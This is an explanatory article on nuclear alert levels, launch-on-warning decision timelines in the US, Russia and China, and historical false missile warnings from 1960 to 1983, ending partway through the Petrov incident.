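# Alert Postures and Launch-on-Warning Risks in Nuclear Forces and Automated Weapons

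## What alert levels are and which weapons are kept ready

An alert level is a defined state of readiness that determines how soon a military force can fire and who may order it to. Armed forces use alert levels for everything from tank companies to nuclear missiles because crews tire and machines wear out, so no force can stay fully ready all the time. The choice of level matters most for nuclear forces. The United States and Russia keep many of their missiles ready to launch within minutes, and both can launch them on sensor evidence of an attack, before any attacking warhead has exploded. A launch based on false evidence would start the war that the missiles are meant to deter.

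An alert level determines how quickly a weapon can fire, who may order it to fire, and which safeguards remain between the order and the shot. Raising the level often shortens the time to fire, lets more people give the order, and removes safeguards, all at once. When a crew takes a warhead out of a guarded store and mounts it on a missile, the missile can fire sooner, but their separation no longer protects against a mistaken or unauthorised launch. A government may also give its commanders authority that it normally keeps to itself. These changes do not have to happen together. An American missile in its silo is ready around the clock, but its crew has no authority to fire it without an order from the president.

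The best-known scale is the American DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, set it up in 1959. In a memo quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), they called a uniform scale "essential in insuring timely, accurate and clear direction" of the commands beneath them. The scale runs from DEFCON 5, which the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes as normal peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, when nuclear war is imminent or under way. The United States first used the system in May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed over the flight of an American U-2 spy plane, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a study of declassified records. It has never declared DEFCON 1.

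A DEFCON number describes the general readiness of a command but is a poor guide to how fast a particular weapon can fire. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of the scale. Records published by the National Security Archive show that 99.5 percent of the country's land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were on high alert at the time.

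### Silos, submarines, bombers and stores

How ready a nuclear weapon is depends mostly on where it is kept. ICBMs in silos are the quickest to launch. The first American models burned liquid fuel and took up to 15 minutes to launch, while the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which followed in the 1960s, could launch in seconds, according to the National Security Archive. Nobody can recall an ICBM after launch. A submarine on patrol also carries its warheads mounted on missiles, but it is hidden at sea, and its crew can fire immediately or weeks later. Bombers on the ground are slower because crews have to load the weapons and fly for hours, and a government can turn a bomber around on the way. Warheads in central storage are slower still, because technicians may have to install components in them, move them and load them on launchers before anyone can fire them.

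Missiles in silos create pressure to launch early because they do not move, so an adversary can find them by satellite years in advance and aim at each one. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how missiles with several independently aimed warheads make this pressure worse, since one of them can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Suppose two rivals each have 100 silo missiles with ten warheads apiece, and every warhead hits. The side that strikes first can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles by firing ten of its own, and it still has 90. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. If every missile carried a single warhead, the attacker would use one missile for each one it destroyed and gain nothing by going first.

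Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. The United States has moved some way towards it by loading only one warhead on each of its 400 Minuteman III missiles. An attacker would no longer destroy more warheads than it used, but the silos remain just as easy to hit. Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they need to keep missiles on high alert so that a first strike cannot destroy them before launch.

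Submarines relieve this pressure. A navy that cannot find them cannot destroy them in a surprise attack, so their owner can wait and still retaliate after a nuclear first strike, whatever happens to its silos. This ability is called a second-strike capability. But Kristensen and Korda also point out that a modern submarine close to another country's coast can hit targets there much faster than an ICBM could, which can leave that country's government less time to decide how to respond.

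### Launching on warning and riding out an attack

Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack, before any attacking warhead has exploded. Riding out an attack means absorbing the strike, then retaliating with the forces that survive. A country that relies on submarines can plan to ride out an attack, but one that wants to use its silo missiles in response to a large first strike has to launch them before the incoming warheads arrive. The warheads' flight time is about half an hour for an ICBM and less for a missile from a nearby submarine.

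Launch under attack is the official American name for the option to launch while an attack is under way. Writers disagree over whether it requires a nuclear detonation first. If it does, a faulty satellite or radar cannot cause a launch on its own. Otherwise, the term is another name for launch on warning. The documents in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) trace the capability's development in the United States from 1959 to 1979.

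Supporters of keeping the option to launch early stress that it obliges no president to use it. They argue that the possibility alone deters an attack on the silos, because an adversary has little reason to strike them if they may be empty by the time its warheads arrive. Critics answer that a posture built around the option pushes leaders towards using it when they have only a few minutes and incomplete evidence.

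Critics call this posture "hair-trigger alert", after a gun that fires at the lightest touch. Officers who have commanded the missiles object to the phrase. They say the president has to give the order, the crews have to authenticate it with codes, and more than one person has to act before anything launches. Their description of the launch process seems right, but the critics object mainly to the deadline, and these safeguards don't give a president more time to find out whether an attack is real. "High alert" is the more neutral term, and here it means ready to launch within minutes.

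### Who keeps what ready in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles. Of these, 4,012 were deployed, meaning mounted on missiles or held at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The alert warheads were all on ballistic missiles, and nearly all belonged to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers belonging to Britain and France.

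| State | Military stockpile | Deployed | What stands ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo missiles and the submarines on patrol; bomber weapons stay in storage at their bases |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silo and mobile missiles, and submarines; all short-range weapons are in central storage |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | At least one submarine on patrol at all times |
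| France | 290 | 280 | Submarine missiles |
| China | 620 | about 34 | Possibly a few mobile missiles and a submarine |
| India | 190 | about 12 | Possibly one submarine on occasional patrols |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Nothing known; warheads in storage |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Nothing known; warheads in storage |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Nothing known; warheads in storage |

*Estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda.*

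Some deployed warheads are not on alert. The United States and Russia together have about 2,970 warheads mounted on ballistic missiles. Even if every alert warhead in the world were theirs, a quarter of the mounted ones would be at lower readiness, presumably because many are on submarines in port.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, and since updated for 2026, lists about 2,100 warheads on high alert. SIPRI's count agrees, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same two analysts lead both counts. The tables differ on India. SIPRI lists about 12 deployed warheads and the Federation lists none, although the Federation notes that one submarine may sometimes carry a few. Kristensen and colleagues think that Pakistan's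 armed forces keep every warhead separate from its missile.

China's posture is changing more than any other state's. For decades it stored its warheads away from its missiles, and it still does so with the great majority. However, the US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. There is no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. The department also believes that China is adopting what it calls an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, which is close to launch on warning. It says China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. These assessments come from a rival, and Kristensen and Korda consider their own figure of 34 deployed warheads very uncertain. SIPRI says only that China and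 India "may now occasionally deploy" a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

The Chinese government restated in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is compatible with that promise only if the warning is true, because otherwise China would be using nuclear weapons first by mistake.

All these figures have become harder to check since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that these arsenals are now without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension,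 but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no negotiations under way in February.

New START did not regulate alert levels, so its end did not by itself put any missile on higher alert. But the United States and Russia lost information about each other's forces. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* lists what the treaty provided: up to 18 on-site inspections a year by each side, about 2,000 notifications a year, and a complete exchange of data every six months. Nearly all of this was classified, so outside analysts relied on the treaty's public summary figures, which both countries stopped releasing in 2023. Their estimates now rest on satellite images, official statements and judgement. The loss matters for alert postures because a government that cannot tell how many warheads its rival has mounted on missiles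 has to guess, and may prefer a high estimate.

### The two errors

Every alert system has to balance the risk of firing when there is no attack against the risk of failing to fire when there is one. A government that demands one more confirmation before it launches is less likely to launch by mistake, but more likely to lose its missiles before the confirmation arrives. Better sensors can reduce both risks. Forces that survive an attack make a failure to fire less damaging. A country with submarines at sea that holds its fire on a true warning may lose its silos, but it can still retaliate. No nuclear-armed state has launched on a false warning or failed to answer a nuclear attack, so the argument over where to set the balance rests on near misses, models and judgement.

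The same trade-off applies to some air defences and autonomous weapons, which have a software-defined alert state, a readiness mode that sets what the weapon may engage and how much human approval it needs. When an operator switches such a weapon from a mode in which a person approves each shot to one in which it fires unless a person stops it, that single change shortens the time to fire, gives the weapon authority to fire and removes a safeguard.

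## How a decision to launch on warning is made, minute by minute

A missile fired from a Russian silo would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. To launch on warning, American officers would have to detect it, judge whether the attack was real, reach the president, obtain an order and pass it to the missile crews before the first warheads arrived. The fullest public account of that sequence is unofficial and comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became one of the posture's best-known critics. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) assigned a time to each step and calculated that the president has about seven minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, leaving the president far less time.

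| Step | Done by | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to command centres | Machine | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are of a threat to North America | People | 4 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president and dial in advisers | People | 4 to 9 | from 4 |
| Head of Strategic Command briefs the president | People | 9 to 10 | before 5 |
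| Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack | Both | 10 to 15 | varies with the radar's position |
| President chooses a response | President | 10 to 17 | by 5 |
| Pentagon checks the president's identity | People | 17 to 17.5 | 5 to 5.5 |
| Pentagon sends the launch order | Both | 18 to 20 | 6 to 8 |
| Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | People | 20 to 22 | 8 to 10 |
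| Silo missiles leave | Machine | 22 to 27 | 10 to 15 |
| Attacking warheads begin to explode | | 27 to 30 | 15 |

*Minutes after the attacking missile's launch. The times for the 30-minute flight are Blair's. Those for the 15-minute flight are arithmetic, and assume that every step after the president's choice takes as long as it does on Blair's timeline.*

### Detecting a launch and judging the threat

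A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. American satellites can automatically detect the heat about a minute after launch and immediately send the data to several command centres, including NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began deploying in 2011 to replace a design from the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

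Strategic Command told its staff how to handle these data in a September 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Hayes (2026), cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* that a newer instruction may have superseded this one and that the military may have modernised much of the equipment, but he considers the basic design unchanged.

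The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using details such as location and direction of flight to judge whether the event threatens American interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer or voice. In each role, performance is tied to the rate of anomalous reports, which are roughly the false or mistaken ones. Strategic Command can adjust the balance, but it accepts that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". A detector sensitive enough to catch the faintest exhaust plume will also react to more glare, while a less sensitive one will miss some missiles.

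Hayes points out that the same instruction repeatedly requires warning to be "unambiguous". He thinks this standard is misleading, if not delusional, for a system that works with degraded information. His criticism is fair if officers take the word to describe the warnings they will receive, but a goal of unambiguous warning is compatible with the admission that some reports will be wrong.

Staff at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, and armies at war may fire hundreds in a day. Most threaten nobody in North America, and many are scheduled launches. The instruction lets either the sensor system or an operator release the first notification, so a report could in principle reach a command centre before a person has examined it. Each report travels over both a fast link and a slower one built to survive an attack, and software at the receiving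 end removes the duplicates. If the data lines or computers fail, sensor crews read their reports out by voice. The missiles that threaten forces overseas have shorter flights, so commanders there use a looser rule and accept more false reports to get warnings sooner.

Human teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then assess the threat, and on Blair's timeline they have until about the fourth minute to report no, medium or high confidence in it. The NORAD commander is responsible for assessing attacks on North America, and Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot make the assessment. If the teams report medium or high confidence, the matter goes to the president. The assessment is therefore the last point at which anyone below the president can end a false alarm on their own authority, by reporting no confidence.

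### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The US military confirms an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a practice it calls dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States detect radio waves reflected off the missile. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can set off a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. If a radar mistakes a passing satellite for a missile, the infrared sensors will not detect a burning engine.

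Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor protects against a natural event or a faulty sensor. It protects less against errors that arise where the two data streams are combined, as in 1979, when a test scenario loaded into the warning system simulated a Soviet attack. Confirmation also depends on both kinds of sensor covering the place the missile comes from. Strategic Command's instruction rates a sensor system "green", the best rating, if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, so even a green system can have gaps.

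*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon at Congress's request, describes two further checks. Analysts interpret the data in light of the international situation, and a conference of officers compares independent sources before settling on an assessment. The first check is strong in quiet times, when a sudden attack would make no sense. It is weaker in a crisis, because an attack then looks more plausible, and so does a false warning of one.

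The order of events matters as much as the number of checks. The radars are the second sensor and the main safeguard against a mistaken launch, but they may confirm an attack only after most of the time for deciding has gone. On Blair's timeline, they begin to detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, after the president has heard the briefing. A president who waits for the radars has nearly all of the seven minutes left to decide on a response if they confirm the attack in the tenth minute, but only two minutes if they confirm it in the fifteenth.

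### The call to the president

Once the warning teams have reported medium or high confidence, officers have about five minutes to find the president and bring advisers onto a secure call. These advisers include the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Blair (2018) wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

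That officer describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly civilian deaths in Russia, and makes a recommendation. Blair's timeline allows a minute for this briefing, and in his earlier article he wrote that it could shrink to 30 seconds. The president may choose a plan from the "football", the briefcase a military aide carries, or do nothing. The plans are prepared in advance because there would be no time to draw one up, although Chambers and colleagues note that planners could adapt them in a slower crisis.

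Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair's timeline gives seven minutes, and his 2018 article gives six or less. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes". None of these figures is official. Lewis's estimate is close to the time left in Blair's timeline if the president waits for a late radar confirmation, so the estimates may differ partly over when the evidence is good enough to act on.

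The time needed to launch after the decision is also uncertain. Blair wrote in 2018 that up to 400 silo missiles could leave within five minutes of the order, but on his 2019 timeline the first leaves after five minutes and the last after ten. In a 1975 study, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in part, the RAND Corporation estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Differences of several minutes matter because the president has only a few minutes to decide.

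A president who decides to launch reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit", and staff in the Pentagon's war room check it against their own copy. They then send the crews an order shorter than a social-media post. It contains the war plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the missiles and a code to authenticate the order. Crews compare the authentication code with one in their safe. If the two match, they aim and unlock the selected missiles and transmit the launch signals. The last of the missiles could be in the air five minutes later.

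Only the silo missiles would have to be launched this quickly. Submarine crews receive the order at the same time, but on Blair's timeline they begin to fire between the 35th and 40th minutes, after Russian warheads have started to explode. American bombers would reach their launch points eight to twelve hours after the attack began. If a president chose not to launch the silo missiles on warning, the rest of the force would be delayed only slightly, provided the order could still get through.

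### When the missile comes from a nearby submarine

The schedule above does not fit into 15 minutes. On Blair's figures, it takes ten minutes to reach and brief the president, and another ten after the decision for the last silo missile to leave. Even with no time for the president to think, the procedure runs five minutes over. If officers reached the president as soon as the warning teams reported, at minute four, and kept the briefing to 30 seconds, the president would have half a minute to choose in time for every silo missile to escape. Blair's faster launch estimate of 2018 raises this to five and a half minutes, but neither figure allows time to find the president.

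A real attack on the silos might leave more time than this calculation allows. The silos are far inland, so submarine missiles may take somewhat longer to reach them than to reach coastal targets. Coastal radars may also detect a missile launched nearby sooner than northern radars would detect one coming over the Arctic. But an attacker could use its submarines against Washington and the command posts while its slower ICBMs were still flying toward the silos. Chambers and colleagues regard a strike on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time, because a president who expected to die or lose contact with the forces might feel pressed to order a launch early.

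Launch on warning is no help against an attack that the sensors miss, and they might miss some weapons entirely. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

### What officers can and cannot stop

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council policy and finds that it rests largely on tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. President Kennedy told a visitor in 1962 that there was no logical reason for it: "History had given him this power." The Defense Department reaffirmed sole authority in November 2024. It was originally meant to keep the decision away from generals, and it still does.

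Neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the president's launch order, and the secretary of defense does not have to confirm it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not of the chain of command. Advisers on the call can argue with the president, and officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. An officer with three minutes and a warning that looks genuine would have little basis for calling retaliation illegal.

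After the president gives the order, there is almost no opportunity to intervene. The war room sends the order straight to the crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same time. Blair thought that Strategic Command could try to send a cancellation but that it would almost certainly arrive too late. The codes let a crew confirm that an order came through the proper channel, but not that the attack that prompted it is real.

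Most of the technical safeguards address a different danger, a launch the president never ordered. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of permissive action links, locks that stop a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. Procedures can still go wrong. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly relayed a practice launch order as a real one, though he gave no date or details.

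American policy also requires people at the critical points. The government promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. Congress stated as policy in the defense act for 2025 that artificial intelligence should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's order. As the table shows, machines do most of the detecting, and people assess the warning, decide how to respond and carry out the launch, but they have little time to question the data they depend on.

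### Policy and preparation

President Reagan's 1981 directive told the armed forces not to rely on irrevocable launches on warning of an attack, but to stay ready to launch bombers, which they could call back. Robert Bell, of President Clinton's National Security Council staff, went further in 1997 and said that American policy was to confirm an attack by detonations before retaliating. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack.

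Critics think this policy means less than it seems to. Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that the military had never accepted the idea of riding out an attack "at the operational level". Butler said it had instead built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Officers called this "jamming" the president. Blair maintained that exercises still rehearsed it, even after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. An internal critique from the Carter administration conceded that a president could decide within minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

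Chambers and colleagues disagree and recommend keeping the option. They make the familiar argument that an attacker might find the silos empty. They also point out that a first strike is less predictable, and so less attractive, when the president would have minutes to act and hundreds of warheads available. They add that the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. If only a few silos were under threat, hundreds of missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers.

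This is a good answer to a warning of two or three missiles, since no sensible president would start a nuclear war to save the forces they threaten. It helps less with a false warning of a massive attack, because a president would be most tempted to launch by mistake in the situation where the option is supposed to be useful. Chambers and colleagues consider a mistaken launch extremely unlikely, partly because staff have correctly identified every past false warning before a president faced a decision. Blair agreed that even the worst Cold War alarms had not reached the president, but reported that several ambiguous ones had in the decade before 2018. He attributed this to the growing number of launches to track and to pressure to start the procedure earlier, on weaker evidence.

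### Russia

Russia's published doctrine allows launch on warning. The *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, which President Putin approved in June 2020, list reliable information about the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions that allow the use of nuclear weapons. The condition does not require a detonation or proof that the missiles carry nuclear warheads. The November 2024 version keeps this condition and adds reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, once they cross the Russian border. Both versions permit a nuclear response without requiring one and leave the decision to the president. Outside analysts disagree over whether he needs the agreement of the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff.

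In October 2018, Putin said that Russia would not strike first but would retaliate once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. The Russian term for such a launch translates roughly as "reciprocal counter strike". In public at least, Russia is more willing than the United States to present such a launch as the normal response.

Russia's warning system has been weaker than the American one. By early 2015 the last of its older early-warning satellites had stopped working, and it didn't launch the first of their replacements, known as Tundra, until that November. In between, it had to rely on radars around its borders, which pick up a missile later than satellites do because they can't detect it until it rises above the horizon. A government without working satellites has to decide faster, and with only one kind of sensor. According to documents at the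 National Security Archive, the early American radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. Satellites made launch on warning much more workable in the early 1970s.

The radars are vulnerable too. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged one near Armavir in southern Russia. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to an attack on military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, and the radar may have been such a site. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which is consistent with the doctrine because it permits nuclear use but does not require it.

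### China

The US Defense Department's 2024 report on Chinese military power also described China's shift towards an early warning counterstrike. In November 2025, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a branch of the department, reported that China had already developed the infrastructure and command structures for launching on warning. If Chinese satellites can alert a command centre as quickly as the department believes, China's first alert would be about as fast as the American one. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China with a missile-warning system.

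Less is known about the minutes that follow. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, has the authority to order a launch, but China has published nothing comparable to SI 534-16, and no outsider has produced a timeline like Blair's for China. Crews also cannot launch a missile on warning while its warhead is in storage, and most Chinese warheads are still stored.

China's statements are compatible with the American assessment but do not confirm it. In a 2015 defence white paper, the government promised to improve strategic early warning and the rapid reaction of its nuclear forces. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese military scholars, had argued in 2013 that China could launch after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way, and that doing so would be consistent with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Later editions took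 a similar position. However, a textbook is weaker evidence of policy than official doctrine. As recently as 2023, Chinese strategists were debating the posture, and most of the country's forces had not adopted it.

Those in favour of China launching on warning can point to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, which together might leave China with too few surviving missiles to retaliate after a first strike. But launching on warning would give the armed forces a larger part in the decision, since party leaders with a few minutes to act would depend on officers to tell them what the sensors had found. Some analysts think this could weaken the Communist Party's absolute control of the military, which would give its leaders a reason to move slowly.

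## How false warnings have arisen and how they were caught

A false warning is a report of an attack that is not happening. The best records are American. The US warning system went wrong several times between October 1979 and June 1980, Congress investigated, and the government has since declassified many of the documents. The Soviet and Russian governments have released much less, and most of what outsiders know about their 1983 and 1995 alarms comes from later statements by people involved.

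### How often the system raised a question

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the three levels of telephone conference that American officers used to deal with possible attacks. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they could see at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, who could take early steps to protect the forces. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would include the president.

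| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

*Counts from Hart and Goldwater.*

Each routine conference followed either a real detection that did not look like a threatening launch or a sensor change that might produce odd readings, so these conferences were not false alarms. Conferences on possible threats were much rarer, about three every two weeks in 1979, and many of these probably concerned real missiles too. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Carter that duty officers conferred on 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year and quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading elsewhere. Computer and communications faults were a separate problem.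 NORAD staff guessed that there were two or three a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

A longer series, usually attributed to NORAD, runs from 1977 to 1984. It includes about 20,800 routine conferences and 1,152 on possible threats. The threat conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. The figures for 1979 match the senators'. The definitions do not support treating these totals as counts of false alarms, as writers sometimes do. By a stricter definition, there were very few false alarms. Brzezinski (1978), Carter's national security adviser, told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since 1960. Each time, NORAD had reported no confidence that an attack was under way.

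### Objects the radars misread

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland showed dozens of Soviet missiles approaching. NORAD went to its highest alert level before officials worked out that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, far longer than one from any missile within range, so a radar can match it to a more recent pulse and greatly underestimate the distance.

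In 1960 the United States had no warning satellites to check the radar against. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a surprise attack hard to believe. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that officers quickly understood the error.

A similar mistake nearly went further on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the American west coast detected what seemed to be a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, listened on the conference call as NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system. He wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

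Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. Odom thought he could have connected Carter instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for Carter to make a confident decision.

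### Test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post, a modified Boeing 747, took off without him.

NORAD was testing software on its warning computers when a simulated attack got into the live display. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Nobody established how the simulated attack got there. NORAD's commander wrote in March 1980 that tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of money.

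Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979 to Carter in the White House memos collected as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the attack on their screens did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches, and the radars had not picked up any missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the first test data to NORAD's declaration that it was confident there was no attack.

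Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert. His account seems the most reliable of the three. Although he had a reason to defend his department, he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, and he admitted that launching the fighters and the command post had been a mistake.

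Brown wrongly assured Carter that he had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everybody first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases of test data passing as real, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the second, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, and on 6 March it helped that the organisers had told every command post about the test 72 hours ahead. NORAD then built a separate test centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, puts the centre's cost at $16 million.

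### A failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began to fail. It replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could reach SAC as 002 or 200.

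The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took any action. It returned at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, and this time it lasted about half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, sets out the sequence:

| Minutes from the first false display | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screens show two missiles, then 200 |
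| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screens show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screens begin to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screens show 220 ICBMs that have supposedly landed already, and the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
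| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's screens received their data by another route and never showed a missile. The satellites and radars detected nothing, and the displays at the command posts showed different attacks with no logical pattern. Hart and Goldwater found that every post recognised the data as false within minutes. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off as a precaution because officers had called a threat assessment conference, although NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

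To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration, and on 6 June the false attack warning came back. The software technicians had installed to catch it did not work. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but Odom's note from that day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and Brown's report both put it below that level.

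As part of the repairs, engineers gave NORAD a screen showing the messages it sent to other posts, which it had previously been unable to see. They also changed the line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC's rule had been to act on any indication of attack, so a faulty chip had led bomber crews to start their engines. SAC now told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

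### Sunlight and a new satellite system

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

He was right. The satellites watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a missile's hot exhaust would stand out against the black of space. That night the sun, the satellite and some high clouds lined up and made reflected sunlight look like exhaust. The engineers had not prepared the system for this.

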